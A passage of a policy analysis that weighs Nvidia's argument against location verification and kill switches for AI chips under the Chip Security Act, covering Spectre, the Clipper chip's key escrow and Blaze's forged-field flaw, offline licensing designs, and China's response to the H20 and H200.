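Industry accounts conflict on whether the technique is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course the company could do it. His account comes from an interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster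 sponsors the bill, so his memory of a private conversation isn't strong evidence by itself, but it fits with Nvidia's December 2025 announcement of its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence.

The two accounts may be less opposed than they look. The physics is simple, and a system in which one chip answers one server is not hard to build. Running it for very large numbers of chips across dozens of countries is harder, because someone has to maintain the servers, keep the register of keys and follow up every chip that fails to answer. If many chips failed to answer for innocent reasons, the few failures that matter would be hard to find.

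### Inspections and company certifications

Besides pings, the Secretary could accept periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site, periodic certifications by a company that it can account for all its chips, or any other mechanism that gives "significant confidence". The June text lets the Secretary vary the choice by region and by company, so the Commerce Department might require pings from a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia but accept certifications from an American cloud company with a data centre in Germany.

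The Commerce Department could satisfy the bill's June text for many exports using only auditors and paperwork, with no technology in the chip. This is easy to miss in descriptions of the bill. American Compass, a conservative policy group campaigning for it, describes it as "requiring location verification technology for advanced AI chips".

An inspector who reads a serial number off a machine in a rack knows where that machine is, to the metre, without having to trust its firmware, but only for that day. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which gives a dishonest operator time to hide things from an auditor. A smuggler would more likely bring chips back, or borrow some, before the auditor arrives. Checking serial numbers would catch borrowed chips, but only short notice would do much to stop smugglers from bringing the original chips back. An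 inspection also costs far more than a ping, so inspectors would rarely visit most sites.

Certifications cost even less, but they depend on the honesty and competence of whoever signs them. To limit that risk, the August 2025 text allowed only companies headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, to certify, and required them to show continuous and secure control over the chips. The June 2026 text extends that control to repair and disposal, which closes an obvious way for supposedly "broken" chips to leave a data centre. It also allows any entity that the Secretary considers reliable to certify. The June text calls these certifications "attestations", but they are a company's assurances and are unrelated to the signed messages that a chip produces.

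Certification suits a large American firm that runs its own data centres abroad and would risk prosecution by lying. It is least effective against intermediaries who buy chips to pass them on, which is the case that worries Congress most. Pings would be more useful there, because an intermediary cannot produce a fast reply from a chip that is already in China and can only offer an explanation for why it isn't responding.

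The table applies the three questions about secrecy, outside control and disabling to each of these mechanisms and to the two that the May 2025 bills would require the Secretary to study. Only those two come close to the controls Reber attacked.

| Mechanism | Place in the bill | Secret from the owner? | Can an outsider trigger it? | Does it stop the chip working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Acceptable in every text since July 2025 | No | Yes, though the owner has to let the inspector in | No |
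| Company certification | Acceptable in every text since July 2025 | No | No; the company operating the chips produces it | No |
| Ping-based verification | Acceptable in every text since July 2025 | No, if the rule is public | Yes, though the owner can block or delay the reply | No |
| Workload verification | For study in May 2025, gone by August | Depends on the design | Probably | Not in itself |
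| Altering a diverted chip's function | For study in May 2025, gone by August | The owner might know that it exists but not when someone will use it | Probably | Yes, or it limits the work |

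## The argument that built-in controls make chips less secure

Reber makes his security case in a few paragraphs and doesn't set it out step by step. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. A remote control built into a chip is a single point of failure, because anyone who gains command of it can disable every chip that has it.
2. Criminals and hostile states will look for a way to command it, and some of them will probably succeed.
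3. The control is part of the hardware, so the manufacturer can't patch it and the owner can't remove it.
4. GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden failure could kill people.
5. So a remote control in GPUs endangers everyone who depends on them, including people in the country that demanded it.

Reber goes further in his heading, where he calls such controls "always" a bad idea. That conclusion also depends on the premise that no benefit could justify the danger. He mentions their purpose, reducing misuse, in half a sentence and never weighs it against the danger.

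### Why a kill switch defeats defence in depth

Reber recommends a layered approach called defence in depth. A data centre might have a firewall, a separate account for each administrator, encrypted storage, and chips that run only approved firmware. An intruder who gets past the firewall still has to get past the other layers, which gives the operator time to notice.

A valid command that reached a kill switch would disable the chip, however good the other layers of security were. A firewall might block the command before it reached the chip, but a switch meant for smuggled chips has to work even when the owner tries to block it. Its designers would have to stop owners from interfering with it, so an honest owner couldn't stop a command sent by a hacker either.

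A remote shutdown command is also a poor way to stop smugglers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The easiest chips to switch off would be those that customers keep online and where they are supposed to be. This is arguably a better objection to the simple kill switch than any Reber gives.

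Some supporters of chip controls want defence in depth too, but to stop a chip's owner from bypassing the controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several layers of protection for this purpose. Those layers would not stop somebody who had stolen the authority to use a control, and they would make it harder for the owner to remove the control afterwards.

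### Spectre and Meltdown

Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018. Both flaws came from speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early to save time. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A malicious program could measure those traces to work out data it had no permission to read, such as passwords. Meltdown exposed the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre let attackers make other programs leak their own data, and affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm.

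The chip makers had known about the flaws since mid-2017 and spent about six months preparing fixes in secret. They and operating system makers then released software and firmware updates, some of which slowed computers down. Researchers kept finding new variants for years. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US cybersecurity officials before the news leaked, so Reber's statement that governments and industry responded "with speed and unity" is generous.

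Reber cites the Spectre episode as proof that everyone used to agree on removing weaknesses from chips. The comparison with a documented control is loose, because nobody wanted Spectre and fixing it only slowed chips somewhat, whereas a government that gave up a chip control would lose the benefit it was meant to provide.

But Spectre supports Reber's argument in a way he doesn't mention. Speculative execution was a deliberate, documented feature, and competent engineers had been building it into mainstream processors for about two decades before anyone published these attacks. Even if a government published the design of a chip control and experts approved it, they could still have missed a flaw.

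The same history weakens the premise that nobody can patch a flaw in hardware. Spectre and Meltdown were hardware flaws, yet companies dealt with much of the danger through updates. Some of those updates depended on a control held by the manufacturer. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019) said that manufacturers encrypt processor patches with one key shared by many processors, and that a sophisticated adversary might discover it. The industry's model response to a chip flaw therefore relied partly on the kind of single point that Reber says is always a bad idea.

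### The law that Reber invokes

No general American statute requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not create them, though Reber attributes this rule to "established law". Some laws come close. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the commission has used it against companies that neglected known security holes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities in digital products, but its main requirements had not taken effect when Reber wrote.

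Congress could still require a control in chips, because a new statute can override an old one. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 already requires phone companies, similarly, to build their networks so that officials with a court order can tap calls. That law is hard to reconcile with Reber's claim that the policy against creating weaknesses was until recently "universally held and beyond question".

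It does support his fear of attackers, though. In 2024 US agencies announced that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into American phone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

### Hospital scanners and data-centre chips

The scanners, radar and casino machines on Reber's list probably fall outside the bill. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, the draft explicitly excludes edge devices, computers that process data where it is collected instead of sending it to a data centre. A GPU inside a scanner would presumably count as one, and a scanner in an American hospital is not an export anyway.

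A weaker version of the premise still holds, because hospitals and other essential services rent computing power from data centres, where one machine may work for several customers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes slowing chips down by degrees, rejects a full-chip kill switch partly because a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. An official who disabled a foreign data centre might not know which services depended on it.

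### The controls that Nvidia already holds

The main reply to Reber is that buyers of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already depend on security features that Nvidia controls. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this point more than a year before his post, arguing that leading companies' chips already had much of what on-chip controls would need.

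Signed firmware is the most powerful of these features. Nvidia digitally signs its GPU firmware with a private key, and only the holder of that key can produce a valid signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small security processor on the H100, a data-centre GPU, checks the signatures before it launches the firmware that manages the rest of the chip.

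Secure boot arranges those checks in a chain. In the newer Hopper and Blackwell generations, the security processor starts from code in read-only memory, then checks a second piece of firmware, which checks and loads a third, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. O'Gara and colleagues call secure boot in general an extreme way of limiting a chip, because a chip with inauthentic firmware doesn't start at all. So Nvidia's GPUs already contain a mechanism that can keep them from working, although inauthentic firmware triggers it rather than a message from outside.

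Attestation keys let a chip prove what it is. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip signs reports about its identity and firmware with another key derived from its built-in secrets. According to Nvidia's documentation, the certificates for these identities lead back to the company's own certificate authority. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the items in a report, including whether secure boot is on.

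These features would fail in different ways. Someone who stole Nvidia's firmware-signing key could sign firmware that disables GPUs, and the chips would run it as if it came from Nvidia. That is close to the harm Reber describes, but the thief would still have to write the firmware and install it on each machine. Someone who stole one chip's attestation key could only make another machine impersonate that chip, and the original chip would keep working.

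Confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data even while the GPU processes it, is a partial exception. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the GPU releases the keys for such a session only after the attestation checks succeed. Anyone who could make the checks fail could therefore block these jobs, though not ordinary ones. The checks can also fail by accident. NVIDIA has warned that a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs also changes the measurements in their attestation reports, so a working chip could fail.

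| Feature | What it does | What an attacker would gain | Would chips stop working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Limits the chip to firmware that Nvidia has approved | The power to pass off malicious firmware as Nvidia's | Yes, if the attacker also got it installed |
| Secure boot | Checks each piece of firmware at start-up | A way to run unapproved firmware on a chip | Not in itself |
| Attestation keys | Prove a chip's identity and the state of its firmware | A way to impersonate a chip | Not the chip itself, though failed checks can block confidential jobs |
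| Remote kill switch | Disables the chip on command | The power to disable every chip it can reach | Yes |

Reber's "always" is too strong, because his own company's chips rely on a single-point control and are safer for it. But researchers who work on treaties between rival states do treat that control as a danger. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out a plan for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI, warns that a chip designer could abuse its "usual authority to sign firmware updates" and suggests a secure way to revoke keys.

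Nvidia can fairly answer that signed firmware protects a chip's owner from intruders, while a kill switch works against the owner. A thief with a stolen signing key would also still have to develop a way of disabling chips, whereas a kill switch would provide one already finished and tested. Gu and colleagues point out that confidential computing doesn't protect availability, so an intruder who controls a server can already stop the work on its GPUs. With a kill switch, the same intruder might stop the work in hundreds of data centres without breaking into any of them.

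This answer is about how much risk a particular control would add to the risks customers already accept. Reber treats every such control as equally unacceptable, which rules out that comparison.

### What researchers say about off-switches

Most technical proposals for disabling chips use licences instead of commands, an approach specialists call offline licensing. Foster's plan is similar. In January 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, described a version that would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when the licence expired (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) then set out a simple design that used firmware.

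CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) said that licensing does not imply "an at-will remote shutdown capability", and did not advocate one. But the authority could still refuse to renew a licence, as with Foster's.

Petrie's 2025 design is the most detailed, and it separates two dangers that Reber treats as one. It would put thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which would block an essential operation unless it had recently received a licence. Anyone trying to run a stolen chip would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the chip. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

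A thief who stole the licensing keys could issue unlimited licences, which would unlock smuggled chips but wouldn't switch any chips off. Honest owners could lose the use of their chips if the keys disappeared or if they lost contact with whoever held them. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and suggests keeping backups in several places, issuing licences that last for days, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

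Some of these precautions conflict. Requiring another party's agreement makes theft harder, but also makes a renewal more likely to fail. In Petrie's main design, long licences wouldn't help after a blackout, because a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. Every GPU in a data centre would need a new licence before it could do anything, possibly while the network was still down.

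Reber is also largely right about patching for designs like this. Petrie would hard-wire the key that checks the licences so that nobody could alter it, but then nobody could replace it if the matching private key leaked. A firmware version would be easier to repair, but Petrie worries that a sophisticated attacker with physical access could defeat it at a single point. Making a control harder for an owner to remove usually makes it harder for the manufacturer to fix.

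Other designs raise similar problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on the chip. It concedes that early versions "may need to compromise on security". In some versions, Ansari writes, the enclosure would permanently disable the chip if it detected an intrusion. A false alarm could then destroy a working GPU.

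Nobody is close to installing such controls. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and classed off-switches and remote disabling as still needing research and lacking working prototypes. That September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described chips that need authorisation to run as a proposal. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over their computers. O'Gara and colleagues leave open what new vulnerabilities licensing might create, and CNAS warned that rushed designs could force hard choices between security and usability.

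The researchers most interested in building these controls share many of Reber's worries about disabling chips. His argument succeeds against a switch that someone can trigger remotely, at least until there is a design that experts have tried hard to break. It is even stronger against a secret switch, because owners can't defend against a feature they don't know about and outside experts can't look for its flaws. It is less conclusive against a published licensing scheme, which has many of the same weaknesses, because a government might reasonably accept them for a small number of chips going to a country where smuggling is common.

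### Why location reporting needs a different argument

Ping-based checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* noted, so most of Reber's argument does not apply to them.

The known weaknesses are also of a different kind, because they result in a false location, which harms the government relying on it much more than the chip's owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the theft of a chip's key as the main security problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an attacker could also take over the servers that do the measuring.

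Nvidia could still argue that location checks make chips less secure, but it would need evidence that Reber doesn't offer. The most promising argument concerns data centres that keep their GPUs off the internet. O'Gara and colleagues list the conflict between location checks and such isolation as an open question. An operator who had to open a connection for the checks would lose a layer of protection, which would weaken security by Reber's own standard of defence in depth.

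The firmware that responds to the location checks might also have bugs. Avellar and Grunewald's plan allows only a limited interface between the location function and the rest of the chip, which should contain the damage from a bug if Nvidia built it well. A central register of the world's AI chips and their locations would also interest spies and saboteurs. These are ordinary engineering risks, and their size depends on the design. Nvidia would have to show that they outweigh the value of catching smugglers.

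That balance would change if a failed check disabled the chip. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", in which a chip would stop working if nobody could verify its location. A network fault or an attack on the measuring servers could then shut down GPUs that had never left their licensed data centre. O'Gara and colleagues already suggest that reliable location reports could help deactivate chips in export-controlled countries.

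## The comparison with the Clipper chip

Spectre and Meltdown were accidents, so Reber used the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, as his example of a chip weakened on purpose. He writes that its flaws could let malicious parties "tamper with the software", which is misleading because the best-known flaw helped users keep the government out. His other two points, about central weaknesses and lost confidence, are better, although they apply more clearly to a kill switch than to location verification.

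### How Clipper came about

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones so well that nobody, including the police, could practically eavesdrop. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative that allowed wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to switch, partly by agreeing to buy a significant number of the devices, according to Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Blaze was starting out as a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time of these events.

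The NSA's design for the Clipper chip relied on key escrow, in which someone holds copies of encryption keys so that the government can decrypt messages when it has legal authority. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (16 April 1993) directed the Attorney General to ask manufacturers to install the chips. It didn't order anyone to use them, and it promised not to conceal law enforcement's access to the keys from the public.

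In February 1994 the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the design a federal standard. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) was voluntary even for government agencies. It referred readers to a classified report for the encryption algorithm, called Skipjack.

### How investigators would have listened in

The system worked like this:

1. The manufacturer gave every chip a serial number and an 80-bit secret called its unit key. Two government agencies each stored one of the two components needed to rebuild that key.
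2. At the start of a conversation, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key and used it to encrypt everything that followed.
3. The sender's chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data to show whether anything had changed. It then encrypted all 128 bits with a "family key" that every compatible chip shared. The device sent the result, the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the message.
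4. The receiving chip checked the field and refused to decrypt the message unless the field passed.
5. An investigator with a court order would record the message and the field, open the field with the family key and read the serial number. The two agencies would look up that number and hand over their components. The investigator would combine them into the unit key, use it to recover the session key, and decrypt the message.

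The agencies were the Treasury's Automated Systems Division and NIST itself, according to the government's *Clipper Q and A* (1994). Each component was as long as the whole key, although people usually describe the components as halves. One component alone revealed nothing about the key, so a corrupt official at one agency couldn't listen to anybody. The check by the receiving chip mattered just as much to the government, because without it users could have left the field out.

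### Blaze's forged field

The NSA gave Blaze prototype encryption cards for computers. The cards used a chip related to Clipper, with the same kind of access field. The agency asked him only to experiment with the cards and agreed that he could publish the results.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the receiving chip could not verify the encrypted session key in the field because it did not have the sender's unit key. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, so a random 128-bit string would pass with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536.

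A user could test random strings on their own chip until one passed, then send that string with the message. The recipient's chip would accept it and decrypt the message. An investigator who decrypted the string would find meaningless digits instead of the serial number and session key.

Each attempt took Blaze's card about 38 milliseconds, and the search needs 65,536 attempts on average, so the expected time is about 42 minutes. A little over a third of searches would take longer. A 42-minute delay would be too long for connecting a phone call but would hardly matter for an email or a stored file. With 60 cards working together, the search could find a field in under 45 seconds.

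Cheating was easier if both users wanted to do it, because the recipient could have their own chip generate a valid field and then feed it back to that chip, so the sender never had to transmit one. Blaze expected people to share software patches for such tricks over the internet, as they already shared ways around copy protection.

Blaze wrote that another programmer, Ken Shirriff, was apparently the first to notice that the checksum might be too short. Shirriff had said so in a public newsgroup on 27 January 1994, about two weeks before the government published the standard. After Blaze's draft became public, NIST (1994) still maintained that key escrow would "provide the security and privacy that Americans want and need".

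### What the flaw says about controls in chips

Blaze stated that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted messages. The methods hindered the wiretapper, and he wrote that in some sense they made users safer, because they removed the access field as a possible source of attack.

Reber's wording isn't strictly false, since people could escape the wiretap by altering software on their own computers, and the government might well have called a drug dealer who did so malicious. But most readers of a post about hackers and hostile states will think he means outsiders who attack users. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* wrongly states that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". CPO Magazine's report on Nvidia's post correctly explains that users could shut the NSA out.

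Blaze's result is evidence that a control may fail to restrict the people it targets. This is a good argument against chip controls on grounds of effectiveness, since smugglers would have every reason to look for a similar trick. But it doesn't support Reber's claim that built-in controls expose honest owners to attack, and it might even mildly reassure a buyer who feared a kill switch.

The same trick would not work against ping-based location verification. Clipper relied on another user's chip to check the access field, using only a short checksum. In a ping, the verifier's own server checks a full digital signature, which nobody could realistically guess, so a cheat would have to extract the chip's secret key. NIST estimated in its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that one version of the Clipper chip would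 resist specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. That estimate is old and concerns a much simpler chip, but it shows that even the government expected its tamper-resistant hardware to be broken eventually.

Reber could have used an argument from Blaze's paper, which discusses how to repair the flaw. The cleanest repair was a longer checksum. A 32-bit checksum would have made the search take about five years on one card, but the 128-bit field had no room for it. Another option was for the chip to destroy itself after receiving too many invalid fields. Blaze warned that an outsider could trigger this by injecting noise into the data a user received. To stop owners from evading the control, the designers would have had to give strangers a way to disable honest people's chips, which is very close to Reber's objection to kill switches.

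### The better arguments from Clipper

In 2011, Blaze thought key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism. One reason was that the growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers.

The public comments on the draft standard had already identified weak points in the storage of keys. One organisation objected that anyone who obtained a chip's unit key could decrypt everything the chip had encrypted or would encrypt. NIST replied that control over the use of unit keys was a matter for escrow procedures, outside the scope of the standard. It also acknowledged that administrative rules, not the chip's design, would have to enforce control by two parties. Reber's phrase "centralized vulnerabilities" fairly describes these weaknesses. Clipper did not test the danger much, though, because only AT&T made a full product with it, and the key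 databases can't have been very useful to an attacker.

Distrust is the best documented of Clipper's problems. NIST received 298 comments from industry organisations and individuals, nearly all opposing the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the total partly reflects its campaigning. Still, 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret algorithm, and some said people would not use encryption they couldn't trust. NIST answered that it had to keep the algorithm, Skipjack, secret because anyone who knew it could build a device without the escrow feature. The control therefore depended on the secrecy that people objected to, and better public relations would not have removed that secrecy.

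Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted guarantees that the voluntary Clipper standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption. Critics of the Chip Security Act similarly worry that location checks will lead to remote disabling. Both fears concern what officials might do later, so a promise about the present version can't entirely settle them.

Eight industry organisations and 28 individuals also predicted that the standard would make American computer companies less competitive abroad. These were forecasts by interested parties, but CSIS maintains that something like this happened. It says European and Asian firms marketed alternatives on grounds of privacy and sovereignty while American companies lost business, but it doesn't quantify the losses. CSIS calls the parallels with the Chip Security Act "striking". Its comparison, which is based on trust and foreign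 sales and doesn't mention Blaze's flaw, is stronger than Nvidia's.

Clipper also failed for an economic reason that has little to do with AI chips. By the 1990s software could encrypt messages at almost no cost, while Clipper required special hardware such as AT&T's device, which sold for more than $1,000. Location checks would be cheap compared with the chips they protect. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for Nvidia's firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 servers, excluding compliance staff and audits.

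The government tried for several years to revive key escrow in other forms, then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed its export rules on encryption. Blaze says only that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end. He also points out that the disaster officials had predicted didn't happen. In the latest annual wiretap report he had seen, investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it didn't stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Reber could have used this to argue that governments tend to overstate their need for built-in access. That argument would not have settled the matter, because police could often find an unencrypted copy of a conversation on somebody's computer, and a missing GPU has no obvious equivalent.

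### How closely the analogy fits

| | Clipper chip | Remote kill switch | Ping-based location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Public programme with a secret algorithm | Could be public or hidden | Public if a law requires it, and the method can be too |
| Access to user data | Yes, the content of messages | Not needed | Not needed, though it reveals a rough location |
| Central secrets | Components of every chip's key, and a family key | Whatever authorises a shutdown | A register of chips and their locations |
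| Voluntary adoption | Yes | Unlikely, since smugglers would decline | No, if the government chooses it as the required check |
| Effect on exports | The government offered easier exports as an incentive | Would probably drive buyers away | Could deter some buyers, but might persuade Washington to allow more sales |

The White House announced Clipper in a press statement and published the steps for a wiretap. Clipper was therefore less secret than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund implies when it rejects the label "Clipper Chip 2.0" for the Chip Security Act and contrasts the bill's open process with "a secret government program". This makes the example more useful to Reber, because people distrusted Clipper even though it was publicly announced. A location check could be more open than Clipper, because its designers could publish everything except the chips' private keys.

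The Action Fund makes a stronger point when it says that location software cannot read a customer's data. Clipper was designed to expose private conversations, whereas neither a ping nor a kill switch needs access to what a GPU computes. The group's remaining objection, that pings need no new hardware, is weaker because software can also contain a backdoor.

A kill switch most resembles Clipper in its reliance on central secrets, and it may well be worse. Someone who stole Clipper's stored keys would still have had to intercept each message, whereas someone who stole the authority to shut down GPUs would only have to reach them. Clipper's agencies had to store secret keys because the system used the same keys to encrypt and decrypt. A location server needs only each chip's public key, which can't be used to impersonate the chip. A thief who copied the server's register would learn where the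 chips were, which is sensitive, but could not use it to control them.

Nobody had to buy a Clipper device, so its commercial failure is weak evidence about whether a compulsory control would fail. A foreign company that wanted Nvidia's best chips could not pick an otherwise identical model without the location check. That makes the control harder to avoid and harder to justify to the customer. In December 2024, eight months before Nvidia's post, CNAS contrasted Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that restricts what software an iPhone will run, as examples of bad and good hardware controls. The Secure Enclave is decent evidence against Reber's "always", but Apple's customers choose it and it protects them from thieves. A location check mainly serves the US government, even if honest buyers benefit from easier access to chips.

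The government used its control over exports to promote Clipper, and the Chip Security Act would use the same kind of power. *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN twelve days after Reber's post, cited Clipper as a precedent for American surveillance through hardware and said that the bill included a remote kill switch. That overstated the bill, but customers deciding whether to trust American chips may not read the text closely enough to notice.

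The Action Fund argues that verification would increase exports, because Washington could approve sales to countries it now considers too risky. That is plausible for buyers who can't get the chips any other way. Foreign firms in the 1990s could write strong encryption themselves, but a competitive AI chip takes years to develop and, as the group notes, China can't yet meet world demand. Nvidia would probably lose customers more slowly than Clipper's critics feared American companies would, at least until those customers could buy competitive chips elsewhere.

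## China's response and whether the denial can be checked

Reber's post did little for Nvidia's sales in China. On 10 August 2025, five days after it was published, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that Nvidia's chips could achieve "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. It said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced, or safe, and reminded readers that they could choose not to buy it. The accusation was more definite than the CAC's, but the Reuters report, carried by The Standard as *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, described no test or leaked design behind it. Earlier that month, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had written that Nvidia must produce "convincing security proofs" to regain the market's trust.

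### From discouraging the H20 to rationing the H200

The notices that Chinese authorities sent to companies that summer discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, but did not ban it, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. In some of them, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of local chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found any security problems in the hardware. Regulators who already had proof of a backdoor would have had less reason to ask the last question, although they may have been gathering more evidence. Nvidia replied that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure".

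Beijing effectively barred H20 sales from August, DW (2026) reported, and Huang later said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. In September the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the US limits. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

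Beijing's handling of the H200 is harder to explain mainly by fear of a backdoor. The chip belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20 but is about six times as powerful. President Trump cleared it for export to China in December 2025. Chinese customs officials at first told agents that it could not enter the country, and DW reported that they gave no clear reason. Then, during a visit by Huang in late January, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters' sources cited in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

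The approvals produced few deliveries. One source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive for customers to turn into orders (The Decoder, *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*). On 24 February, a US export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By mid-July a few had arrived, a number another official called "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

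ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by August 2026. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

### Security or industrial policy?

The CAC cited security as its reason for the summons, and there is some evidence that the concern was real. Officials were strictest about government work, just as they had earlier kept Tesla cars and iPhones out of certain institutions. Given the bills in Congress, a cautious official in Beijing could reasonably have kept Nvidia hardware out of sensitive systems without any evidence about the H20.

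There is more evidence for industrial policy, and some of it is older. Bloomberg reported in September 2024, eight months before the Chip Security Act, that officials were urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20. Beijing had also introduced energy efficiency standards that the H20 didn't meet. The September 2025 order came from the cybersecurity regulator, but the Financial Times described it as part of a wider effort to reduce reliance on American technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips* (2025). When officials discussed conditions for importing the H200, they considered requiring buyers to also take a quota of domestic chips. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that companies still had to explain in July 2026 why a local product wouldn't do.

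The rule about keeping H200s abroad is especially hard to explain by fear of a kill switch. A remote shutdown would work as well in a Malaysian data centre as in Shanghai, and a foreign government under American pressure could also seize the machines. The rule would make more sense if the worry was that the chips could reveal the location of Chinese data centres. But Deccan Chronicle reports that the rule is meant to support the growth of domestic chipmakers, which fits both the limit and the exceptions to it. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, interprets the January approvals similarly in the institute's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. In her view, China's leading AI companies still needed Nvidia's chips to keep pace, regardless of what Beijing said about Chinese chips.

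China may also have been bargaining. Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, told Reuters in January that Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls when Trump visited in April.

Security and industrial policy also overlap. Washington cut off China's supply of the H20 in April 2025 without using a kill switch, so even a Chinese planner who fully believed Reber's post would have had a good security reason to develop domestic suppliers. Calling the CAC's concern a pretext would oversimplify the record, but the pattern of approvals suggests that suspicion of a backdoor did not decide most commercial purchases.

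Even some buyers with close ties to the Chinese military weren't deterred. Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology bought servers with Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to procurement notices described in DW's *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器*. Harbin's notice dates from July 2025, the month of the summons, and Beihang's from March 2026. Leong (2026) reported a similar purchase of H200s in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*. These purchases are weak evidence about whether the chips have backdoors, because the universities may have run them on isolated networks or accepted the risk.

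### The trackers in the boxes

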